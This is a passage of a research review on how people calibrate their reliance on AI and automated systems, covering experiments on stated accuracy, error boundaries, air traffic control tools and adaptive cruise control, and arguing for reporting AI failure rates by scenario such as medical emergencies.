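After the feedback in the first speed-dating experiment, all ten groups agreed with the model more often, including people who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just learned that it had been right 80% of the time. If people had been comparing the two figures, the people who had read the 95% figure should have followed the model less.

Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's score with their own, which was on the same screen. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. The data from the second experiment mostly fit this explanation too. The exception was people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and did even worse themselves. They did not follow it significantly more afterwards, perhaps because their disappointment with the model offset what they learned about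 themselves.

The researchers suggest asking people to make predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how accurate their own judgement is. This could work for tasks with quick feedback, but a person deciding whether their chest pain is serious can't practise on 20 earlier cases.

He and colleagues studied people who received no feedback on their performance. In their main experiment, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, using details such as the applicant's income and credit history. As in the dating experiments, they could change each decision after seeing the system's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third group read the same figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid or the punctuality of French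 trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on reliance. The analogies may have made people's decisions worse. People who read them made the right decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for people who read the figure alone and 54% for people who read neither. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%.

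Difficulty understanding a percentage does not seem to have been the problem. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding of the system more highly but relied on it no more than the others did. He and colleagues did not test whether these participants actually understood it better. Of the 57 people who criticised the analogies, 14 said that the percentage was enough by itself. In a follow-up experiment, 248 people saw all three analogies, and their reliance on the system did not differ noticeably from one analogy to another.

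He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their skill at judging loans. The analogies may have made this worse by reminding participants that the system could be wrong, but not that they could be wrong too. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing.

Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, who found that stated accuracy affected reliance mainly when they compared figures of 90% or more with lower ones. A figure of 75% is much closer to the lower group. The loan experiment could also easily have missed a smaller effect, because He and colleagues chose their sample size to detect one equivalent to an η² of about 0.06, roughly the largest effect of the stated figure in the first speed-dating experiment.

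If people do overrate their own judgement, warning them about a scenario the model handles badly could reduce their reliance on it without making them any safer. In these experiments, people who rejected the model's advice had only their own opinion to fall back on. A patient who reads that a chatbot misses half of all emergencies can ring a doctor, but might instead decide for themselves that nothing is wrong.

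### Judging a model by whether it agrees

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people who have no accuracy figure judge a model by how often it agrees with them. They first ran a pilot study to find speed dates on which most people confidently gave the same answer. They then showed 20 of these dates to 301 new participants. The model agreed with the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the dates, depending on the group, but was right on exactly 70% in every group.

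Everyone then saw the same predictions for ten more dates, chosen because people tended to feel unsure about them. Participants whose model had always taken the popular view followed the model more than those whose model had done so only 40% of the time (*d* = 0.34 for agreement and 0.49 for switching). They also thought it was more accurate, although it was not, and agreed with it more often even when it was wrong.

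Agreement is a particularly bad guide when a person and a model make the same mistake. A man who mistakes his heart attack for a dental problem, for example, may trust a chatbot more because it agrees with him.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then followed the model more if its accuracy was higher, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable overall effect. This is a good argument for publishing an overall accuracy figure, which may be a better guide for people than how often the model agrees with them.

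However, the score came entirely from dates that people tended to feel sure about, while the researchers measured reliance using dates that people tended to feel unsure about. Participants therefore let a figure from one type of case influence them on another. Nobody had told them about the difference, just as a patient who is shown only an average isn't told that it comes almost entirely from routine questions.

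Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people who received no accuracy figure, examined which disagreements with the model made people rely on it less. Among participants who mostly agreed with the model on dates they felt sure about, disagreements about such dates lowered reliance more than disagreements about dates they felt less sure about. The researchers suggest that people see these disagreements as obvious mistakes by the model. A patient who doesn't know that their symptoms are dangerous would not see a chatbot's failure to recognize an emergency as an obvious mistake, so they might not lose trust in it until they got worse.

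### Adding more information about the system

Developers could try to solve these problems by telling users much more about a system than its overall accuracy. Suresh and colleagues tested this with 175 adults on two difficult tasks, telling apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs showed more people. Participants answered some questions without advice and others with a model's recommendation, which was wrong half the time.

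The researchers sometimes added four short videos to the recommendation, explaining how the model worked, what training data it used, how accurate it was on that type of image, and how it had reached its answer, for example by showing the probability it gave to each animal. For some questions participants could choose which videos to watch, and for others they had to watch all four.

The extra information made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People also followed wrong recommendations on tasks they would usually have got right by themselves, even when they knew a lot about machine learning or when the information suggested that the model was unsure. The extra detail seems to have made the model more persuasive without helping people tell when to ignore it.

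This result suggests that more disclosure does not always reduce over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence against reporting failures by scenario. The researchers presented the accuracy for each type of image along with three other videos, so its separate effect is hard to isolate. The model's accuracy also ranged from 72% to 93% across image types, so none of the figures showed participants a scenario in which it failed as often as it succeeded.

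## How people guess where an AI will fail when nobody tells them

Most people who use an AI have never seen a breakdown of its accuracy by type of question. They decide when to trust it based on the mistakes they have noticed and what they assume is easy for an AI. A breakdown helps them only if it improves on these guesses.

### Learning from an AI's mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn when to override an AI. They define the AI's error boundary as a function that returns "true" for cases the AI answers correctly and "false" for the rest. A user who knew the boundary exactly would follow the AI whenever it was right and override it whenever it was wrong. Real users learn the boundary only roughly, from a limited number of cases.

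Two equally accurate AIs can differ in how easily people learn their error boundaries, partly because one boundary can be more complex than the other. Suppose an AI advises doctors on which patients need extra care. A doctor has one rule to learn if the AI is wrong only about young patients with low blood pressure, and two if it is also wrong about old patients with high blood pressure.

The other reason is randomness. An AI that is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure, and right about everyone else, has a consistent error boundary. If it is wrong about only 90% of those patients, a doctor who has learned to override it for them will sometimes reject good advice.

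Bansal and colleagues tested both properties in an online game in which workers on Mechanical Turk checked objects on an assembly line for defects. The objects differed in features such as colour, shape and size. For each object, an AI called Marvin gave a recommendation, and the worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting made sense only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. The workers saw the result after every round.

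Even simple rules took a while to learn. One worker had a version of Marvin that got every small circle wrong. The worker learned to reject small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those, and then accepted a small red one again. Most of the worker's mistakes came before about round 45.

Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. In some versions of the game, Marvin was always right when the rule did not apply and was wrong 70%, 85% or 100% of the time when it did. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in all of these versions, but more slowly when the errors were less consistent. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time when it did not, and the share barely rose, staying close to half.

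The payoffs may partly explain that last result. When the rule did not apply, accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents a round in the other versions but only 1 cent on average in this one, so workers had less to gain from learning the rule. Each version also had only 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which probably made learning look easier than it was.

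The imaginary health assistant, which fails on 50% of emergencies and 1.5% of routine questions, also makes errors on both sides of its boundary. Its users would get much less practice than Marvin's. In 200 requests, the assistant would on average get one emergency and about three routine questions wrong. People who learned from experience would mostly learn about routine mistakes, and might discover mistakes on emergencies only when one harmed them.

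### Guessing from one question to another

When people have no experience of an AI in some area, they have to generalise from what they have seen it do elsewhere. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this process as a human generalization function. A person starts with a belief about how likely a model is to answer a certain question correctly, then sees it answer a different question and may revise that belief. The function gives the revised belief for any pair of questions. For example, someone who sees a model answer a university physics question might expect it to manage elementary maths, but conclude nothing about Japanese literature.

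These beliefs affect how well a model performs in use, because people choose which questions to give it. Number the possible questions from 1 to *n*. Write *t* = 1 for a question the model answers correctly and *t* = 0 for one it gets wrong, and write *h* for that question's share of everything people delegate to the model. Then:

performance in use = h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + … + hₙtₙ

An ordinary benchmark uses a similar sum, with the same shares for every model. Here the shares depend on what people believe about the model, so a better model can score worse.

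Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do any maths. Suppose the user has 100 questions of each type. The last column adds a case they do not discuss, where the user has an accurate breakdown of B's abilities.

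| | Model A | Model B | Model B with a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions delegated | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Performance in use | 100% | 67% | 100% |

B can answer everything A can, but performs worse in use. The formula ignores the value of B's 100 extra right answers, so the user is worse off with B only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That may well be true in medicine. With the breakdown, the user gets the extra right answers without the wrong ones.

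Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question and neither is always right or always wrong. The proof assumes that people give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the other model only a question it gets right, so it does not show that people tend to choose questions this way.

### What the survey found

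The researchers ran an online survey to see how people generalise. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements.

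In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, for most pairs, seeing an AI's answer to one question did not change people's beliefs at all about how it would do on the other. This is partly sensible, since one answer is weak evidence about an unrelated subject. It also means that seeing an AI fail on one question gives people little warning about most others.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. On 492 new pairs it scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. Wrong answers appear to affect beliefs more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change if the first answer was wrong and 32% if it was right.

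Vafa and colleagues next compared these beliefs with the answers of eight models. They gave a model a higher score when people expected it to succeed on questions it got right and fail on questions it got wrong. They varied how much the questions it got wrong counted, to represent users who would delegate a question only if they were at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure of a right answer.

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
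|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. In the last column, GPT-4 is only 0.013 below Alpaca, the highest scorer. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. Making fewer mistakes also does not raise a model's score. A model that fails on 10 questions in 100 can score below one that fails on 50 if the first model's failures are slightly more surprising. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4 would have given people more wrong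 answers than Alpaca, and GPT-4 would probably have given them fewer.

At the setting in the last column, the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that people would give to questions the model gets wrong. It was between 0.379 and 0.392 for all eight models, so people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of success on the questions it failed.

### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

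People may guess badly because they judge an AI as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI Performance* with 414 questions from an international school maths test. We usually assume that a person who can answer a hard question can answer an easier one, and that failing an easy question is a sign of low ability. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for human test-takers, but it was no more likely to be right on questions that people found easy.

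The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, people thought ChatGPT had about an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to do better on questions that were easy for humans, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Their beliefs explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance from question to question, compared with 39% for predictions about humans.

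In Lee and See's terms, these people's trust was well calibrated overall but had almost no useful specificity. Telling them that ChatGPT was 82% accurate would hardly have helped, because they already believed that.

Dreyfuss and Raux also built a mathematical model of how such beliefs would affect a firm that could use AI for an easy task, a hard task or both. In the model, the firm never settles on using AI for only one of the tasks, even when that would be most profitable. If the AI seems much better than a worker at one task, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability and must be better at the other task too. A patient might similarly assume that a chatbot that can interpret a complicated blood test must be able to recognise an asthma attack.

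People may expect an AI to resemble humans in its choices as well as its accuracy. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to the choices people made than to those GPT-4o made.

It is less clear that people avoid an AI because its mistakes look strange. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

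People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. If the tool's failure rate had stayed the same, a fair bid would have been 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents while the fair bid fell by 20, although participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. Bids did not clearly differ between people who saw failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on complex ones (25 cents). The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one.

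Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of failures if the pattern is clear. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, the pattern was easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, but chatbot users don't see tasks arranged this way.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

A chatbot looks the same whether someone asks about grammar or chest pain, which may encourage people to form one opinion of everything it does. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers had written its answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did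 ten rounds of each task, in random order. Each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

When people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the previous task believing the AI was 90% accurate would start the grammar task with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who believed it was 30% accurate. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task is some evidence about its performance on others. But here that evidence was misleading, and people's beliefs about the AI strongly predicted whether they let it answer.

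Ten rounds with immediate feedback did not quickly correct these beliefs. The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require:

change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one. The term *n₀* is the firmness of the person's starting belief, measured in imaginary earlier answers. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, and the first answer is wrong. Their belief should drop by 0.8/11, or about 7 percentage points. Participants changed their beliefs by about half the amount the formula gives, so this person's belief would drop by less than 4 points.

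The researchers estimated *n₀* by asking participants how a right or wrong answer would change their opinion. Careless answers to that question may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, slow learning is a particular problem with rare failures, since users may see only one or two.

The carry-over seems to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that, for most pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one doesn't change people's beliefs about the other. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, because their participants saw one answer and those in the carry-over study saw ten. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) is closer to Biswas and colleagues, finding that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

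### Newer models

The models that Vafa and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are outdated. Researchers have since found that newer models also perform unevenly, but they measured the models' failures, not whether users expect them.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when a model defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met the researchers' requirements. It also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote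 lines that did not rhyme.

People who can define a concept well can usually use it, which is why exams work. A user who assumes the same of a chatbot may be badly misled. These models are now out of date, and later ones may have a smaller gap between explaining a concept and using it.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes failures that users could easily overlook. It simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields and found that even the leading models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were infrequent but severe, and they built up without warning. Marvin's workers learned from their losses because they saw the right answer after each round, but someone who doesn't notice that a document has changed can't learn from the error.

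### Whether a breakdown could do better

Vafa and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help people understand where a model performs well. Biswas and colleagues propose showing a reliability indicator for each subject. Neither group tested its idea, but other researchers have tested interfaces that show an AI's weak spots.

Reporting an AI's failures by scenario is worth trying because people seem able to estimate its average accuracy reasonably well while being almost completely wrong about where it fails. A breakdown addresses that mistake, and users can also learn about rare failures before they experience one.

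But breaking down an AI's accuracy by category helps users predict failures only if the categories separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. If Dreyfuss and Raux had published ChatGPT's accuracy for easy, medium and hard maths questions, all three figures would have been close to 82%. This would have corrected people's belief that ChatGPT was more reliable on easy questions, but it would not have shown them which questions it would fail. In an even harder case from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. No description a user could apply in advance would separate those two puzzles.

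A category based only on subject can be too broad, as with emergencies filed under "questions about symptoms". A single accuracy figure for poetry would combine explaining a rhyme scheme, which GPT-4o did well, with writing one, which it did badly.

The survey method that Vafa and colleagues used could test whether reporting failures by scenario helps. Researchers could ask people how likely a current model is to answer various questions correctly, show them its failure rates by scenario instead of a single answer, and ask again. Comparing both sets of estimates with the model's real answers would show whether people got better at predicting its failures and whether they lost confidence in its correct answers.

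## Air traffic controllers and drivers told where automation is weak

Years before people could ask chatbots for medical advice, researchers tested how people respond when told in advance where an automated system is weak. They studied air traffic control tools and cruise control for cars. Each system did one narrow job, and the researchers mostly described its weaknesses in words instead of giving failure rates. But the experiments directly address whether people use information about weaknesses and whether it makes them distrust a system where it works well, which are the last two steps of the argument for reporting failures by scenario.

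### Controllers warned about one kind of traffic

Air traffic controllers have to spot conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave controllers an automated tool to help them find conflicts in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis told only one of the two groups of controllers that the tool would do worse in these scenarios.

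The informed controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight than the others did, as Masalonis had predicted. Overall, the two groups performed equally well, but the informed controllers reported more conflicts, both real and mistaken.

Psychologists call this a shift in bias, and they distinguish it from a gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell real conflicts from safe pairs. Write *H* for the share of real conflicts that a controller reports and *F* for the share of safe pairs that the controller wrongly reports. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then:

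sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A controller with a lower bias is more willing to report a conflict. The following hypothetical figures show how two controllers with the same sensitivity can behave differently.

| | Uninformed controller | Informed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts reported | 80% | 90% |
| Safe pairs wrongly reported | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 2.12 | 2.12 |
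| Bias | 0.22 | −0.22 |

Whether such a shift is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 of 1,000 pairs are real conflicts, the informed controller catches nine instead of eight but raises 198 false alarms instead of 99. The shift is worthwhile only if missing a conflict is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true when a missed conflict could lead to a collision, although false alarms also take the controller's attention away from other aircraft. Patients who learn that a chatbot misses emergencies might change in the same way, going to hospital more often without getting better at telling which symptoms are dangerous.

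Overall, the informed controllers were also more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually right. This suggests that the warning about Free Flight did not make them suspicious of everything else the tool did. However, Masalonis measured acceptance by asking controllers how they had used the tool's information, and people do not always describe their own behaviour accurately. The overall measure could also include cases where controllers accepted bad advice in Free Flight.

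Trust was related to unquestioning acceptance only among the uninformed controllers. Perhaps they relied mostly on their general feeling about the tool, while the informed controllers could decide according to the situation. The abstract of Masalonis's paper gives the direction of each result, but not the number of controllers or the size of any effect, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

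### Novices with a reference card

Masalonis later helped run a related experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. For *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (2017), Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis recruited 16 volunteers from an FAA research centre who had no experience of managing air traffic flow. In each of ten scenarios, the volunteers had four minutes to send five aircraft around a storm. They chose each new route from six options and scored points for avoiding bad weather, congestion and delay.

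In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. The volunteers could look up the details of other routes, but each check took three seconds. Meanwhile, they had to monitor congestion elsewhere and deal with incoming messages. Quiet scenarios had four of each side task, and busy ones had ten.

The tool used one of two algorithms. Algorithm X gave good recommendations for eastbound flights and poor ones for westbound flights, while Algorithm Y did the reverse. All the volunteers knew that the tool's quality would vary. Eight of them also saw three slides explaining this rule and kept a printed card that summarised it. Before each scenario, the screen showed everyone the direction of flight and the algorithm, but the other eight volunteers could not easily work out from these how reliable the tool would be.

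The volunteers gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Question | Told the rule | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| How well did the tool perform? (after unreliable scenarios) | 4.03 | 4.75 |
| How well did the tool perform? (after reliable scenarios) | 7.19 | 5.46 |
| How well did the tool perform? (at the end) | 7.13 | 5.00 |
| How much did you trust the tool overall? (at the end) | 6.25 | 4.88 |
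| How likely were you to use its suggestions? (at the end) | 6.56 | 4.81 |

People who knew the rule rated the tool about three points higher when it was reliable, while the others' ratings differed by less than one point. Those who knew the rule also said they relied on the tool more when it was reliable, while the others said they relied on it about equally in both cases. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation gave people's trust more resolution and specificity. But the reliance results are again self-reports, not counts of how often people took a recommended route.

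Learning about the tool's weaknesses did not make people trust it less overall. They trusted it more, but that difference could be due to chance in a sample of 16.

The two groups scored about equally in quiet scenarios, but the informed group scored higher in busy ones. Woroch and colleagues explain that people with time to spare could check the routes themselves, so they had less need to know when to trust the tool. The benefit was fairly small, since both groups averaged between about 4,000 and 4,300 points.

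The researchers detected no difference in this benefit between scenarios where the tool was reliable and scenarios where it was unreliable. The informed volunteers may have gained as much by accepting good advice quickly as by rejecting bad advice. Quick acceptance would help a busy traffic manager, but a warning about a chatbot's performance in emergencies has to make people reject bad advice. The tool's bad advice was also quite mild. When it recommended a single route in an unreliable scenario, that route was the second or third best of the six.

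The volunteers had an easier task than most users of a failure report would have. They could read the rule on the card instead of remembering it, and the screen showed which case they were in. A patient with chest pain would see no label on the screen saying that it is an emergency.

Woroch and colleagues deliberately avoided giving percentages. They cite an experiment by Wiegmann (2002) in which some people who had read that an automated aid was 80% reliable agreed with it about 80% of the time. This sounds sensible but is a mistake unless they can tell which 20% of its answers are wrong. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. Someone who follows it on a randomly chosen share *a* of the questions, and gives the opposite answer on the rest, will be right with probability:

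a² + (1 − a)²

People who follow an 80% reliable aid only 80% of the time, and do the opposite otherwise, will be right 68% of the time, so they would do better to follow it every time. People could make the same mistake with a failure rate for a single scenario. A patient who reads that a chatbot misses half of all emergencies might follow its advice in half of their own emergencies, when the sensible response is to go elsewhere every time. A report could avoid this by recommending what to do alongside the rate, although the FAA experiment did not compare words with numbers.

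### Drivers given three accounts of the same cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to stay a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) examined how drivers' opinions of such a system depend on what they first learn about it. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the same experiment.

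Fifty-one people drove a 56-kilometre stretch of motorway in a simulator three times over six weeks. They all used the same cruise control, but each of three matched groups of 17 read a different description of it. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one warned of problems that never occurred.

During each drive, participants also worked on a visual search task that took their eyes off the road. They could choose how much of it to do, and the researchers used this to measure awareness of danger, because a driver who expects trouble should put the task aside.

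| Description | Trust over the three drives | Awareness of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers did less of the search task when a known problem could arise |
| Problems left out | Fell steadily | Drivers did less of the task only after they had met the problem once |
| False problems added | Started lower, then rose | Awareness of the false problems had faded by the second drive |

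The correctly informed drivers trusted the system increasingly over time, even though they saw it fail. The drivers who had read the idealised description saw the same failures, lost trust and did not regain it. The dissertation concludes that failures need not damage trust if people know about them beforehand. If this holds for AI products, any trust a developer gains by hiding a weakness will last only until users discover it.

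The correctly informed drivers came to trust the system more overall without becoming careless. They paid more attention to the road in the situations where the system might fail.

The group given the idealised description learned to be careful only by running into the problem. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the first encounter could be a crash, and crash statistics published afterwards would not help that driver.

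Other driving research suggests that understanding a system matters more than general trust in it. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* compared drivers who had a strong understanding of cruise control with drivers who had a weak one. The two groups scored 93% and 66% on a knowledge test before driving. The drives included situations the system might not handle, such as a slow-moving motorcycle ahead, so that the researchers could measure errors caused by poor understanding.

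Drivers can also learn from practice. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* describes an experiment in which people used adaptive cruise control in a simulator over four sessions. One group faced only routine situations that the system could not handle, and the other also faced rare ones. Both groups' understanding improved, but a driver's overall score could rise even as they forgot about a rare problem, just as a system's overall accuracy can rise while it gets worse in emergencies.

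### Forgetting failures that have not happened yet

Drivers in the cruise control experiment tended to forget problems that they had read about but never encountered. This was partly a good thing in the group given the overly critical description, because the problems did not exist. A second experiment, reported by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, is more worrying. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route on a real road ten times over two months.

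The drivers' trust rose quickly at first, then more slowly. It levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and did not fall afterwards. But the drivers again tended to forget limits they had not experienced, even though the manual described them accurately.

Psychologists have found a related pattern in simple gambles. In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between pairs of options for small amounts of real money. Half read a description of each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click produced one outcome at random, and students could click as often as they wanted before making a choice that counted.

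One of the choices resembles the decision to guard against a rare failure. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. People who read about a rare event acted as if it were more likely than it was, while people who learned from experience acted as if it were less likely. Researchers call this the description-experience gap.

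Part of the explanation is that students took small samples, typically 15 clicks in total, or about seven per button. Most of them (78%) saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. Twenty-five students learned by clicking before they chose between a certain loss of 3 and a possible loss of 32. Twelve of them had seen the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

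Recent outcomes also had more influence than earlier ones. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. So even someone who has seen a rare failure may give it less weight as time passes without another.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is psychological. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it comes from sampling error, since people who have seen too few rare events will underestimate them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. If sampling error is the whole problem, an accurate figure in a failure report gives people the information their experience lacks. If people also neglect rare events they know about, they may ignore the figure even when they remember it.

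The students in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had either a description or experience. Users who read a failure report and then use the system have both, as did the drivers in the two cruise control experiments. For limits the drivers never encountered, experience seems to have gradually replaced the description.

### One failure in 200

Suppose a system fails once in every 200 encounters with some situation, and each user meets that situation 20 times. If the failures are independent of each other, the probability that a user never sees one is:

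(1 − 1/200)²⁰ = 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

About 90% of users will therefore never see the system fail in that situation. Each user would need to encounter the situation 139 times before more than half of users had seen a failure, and 598 times before 95% had.

The developer sees far more cases than any one user. If a million people use the system, they meet the situation 20 million times, and about 95,000 of them experience a total of about 100,000 failures. The other 905,000 see no failures, so their experience seems to contradict the developer's warning.

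Twenty successes in a row are very weak evidence against the warning. A user would certainly see them if the warning were false and the system never failed, but would still see them 90% of the time if the warning were true. These probabilities are so close that the user should hardly change their mind. Even if the system failed 10% of the time, about 12% of its users would see 20 successes in a row.

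A user who trusts the developer's tests can combine them with their own experience. Suppose the developer tested the situation 1,000 times and found five failures, a rate of 0.50%. After the user sees 20 successes, the combined record is five failures in 1,020 cases, or 0.49%. Users should take the warning almost as seriously as before, so those who forget about the problem at this point are making a mistake.

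The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary health assistant, although it fails in a different way. One request in a hundred is an emergency, and the assistant fails in half of these, which is one request in 200. If every request is equally likely to be an emergency, about 90% of people who make 20 requests will not see such a failure.

For most of these people, however, the reason is that they have had no emergency. About 82% will make 20 requests without one. They have no direct evidence against the warning, unlike a driver who has passed safely through a risky situation 20 times. In their first emergency, the assistant has a 50% chance of failing. The warning must still influence what they do then, perhaps years after they read it.

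### When to repeat a warning

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, for example on the displays built into most modern cars. This advice follows from the finding that drivers forget limits they never encounter, but neither cruise control experiment tested reminders.

By the second drive in the simulator, drivers were already less aware of the problems that had never occurred, so an annual reminder would probably come too late. On the real road, most learning happened in the first few drives. The dissertation therefore suggests explaining what a system can do mainly in that early period. Reminders about rare failures would have to continue for longer, because users are unlikely to experience those failures themselves.

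Reminders on a fixed schedule suit a driver who meets the risky situation every week better than a patient who may have one emergency in ten years. With monthly reminders, the patient would get 120 messages in that time for one emergency in which a reminder might help. Showing the warning when the situation arises might be better, much as the FAA volunteers could consult their card at the start of every scenario.

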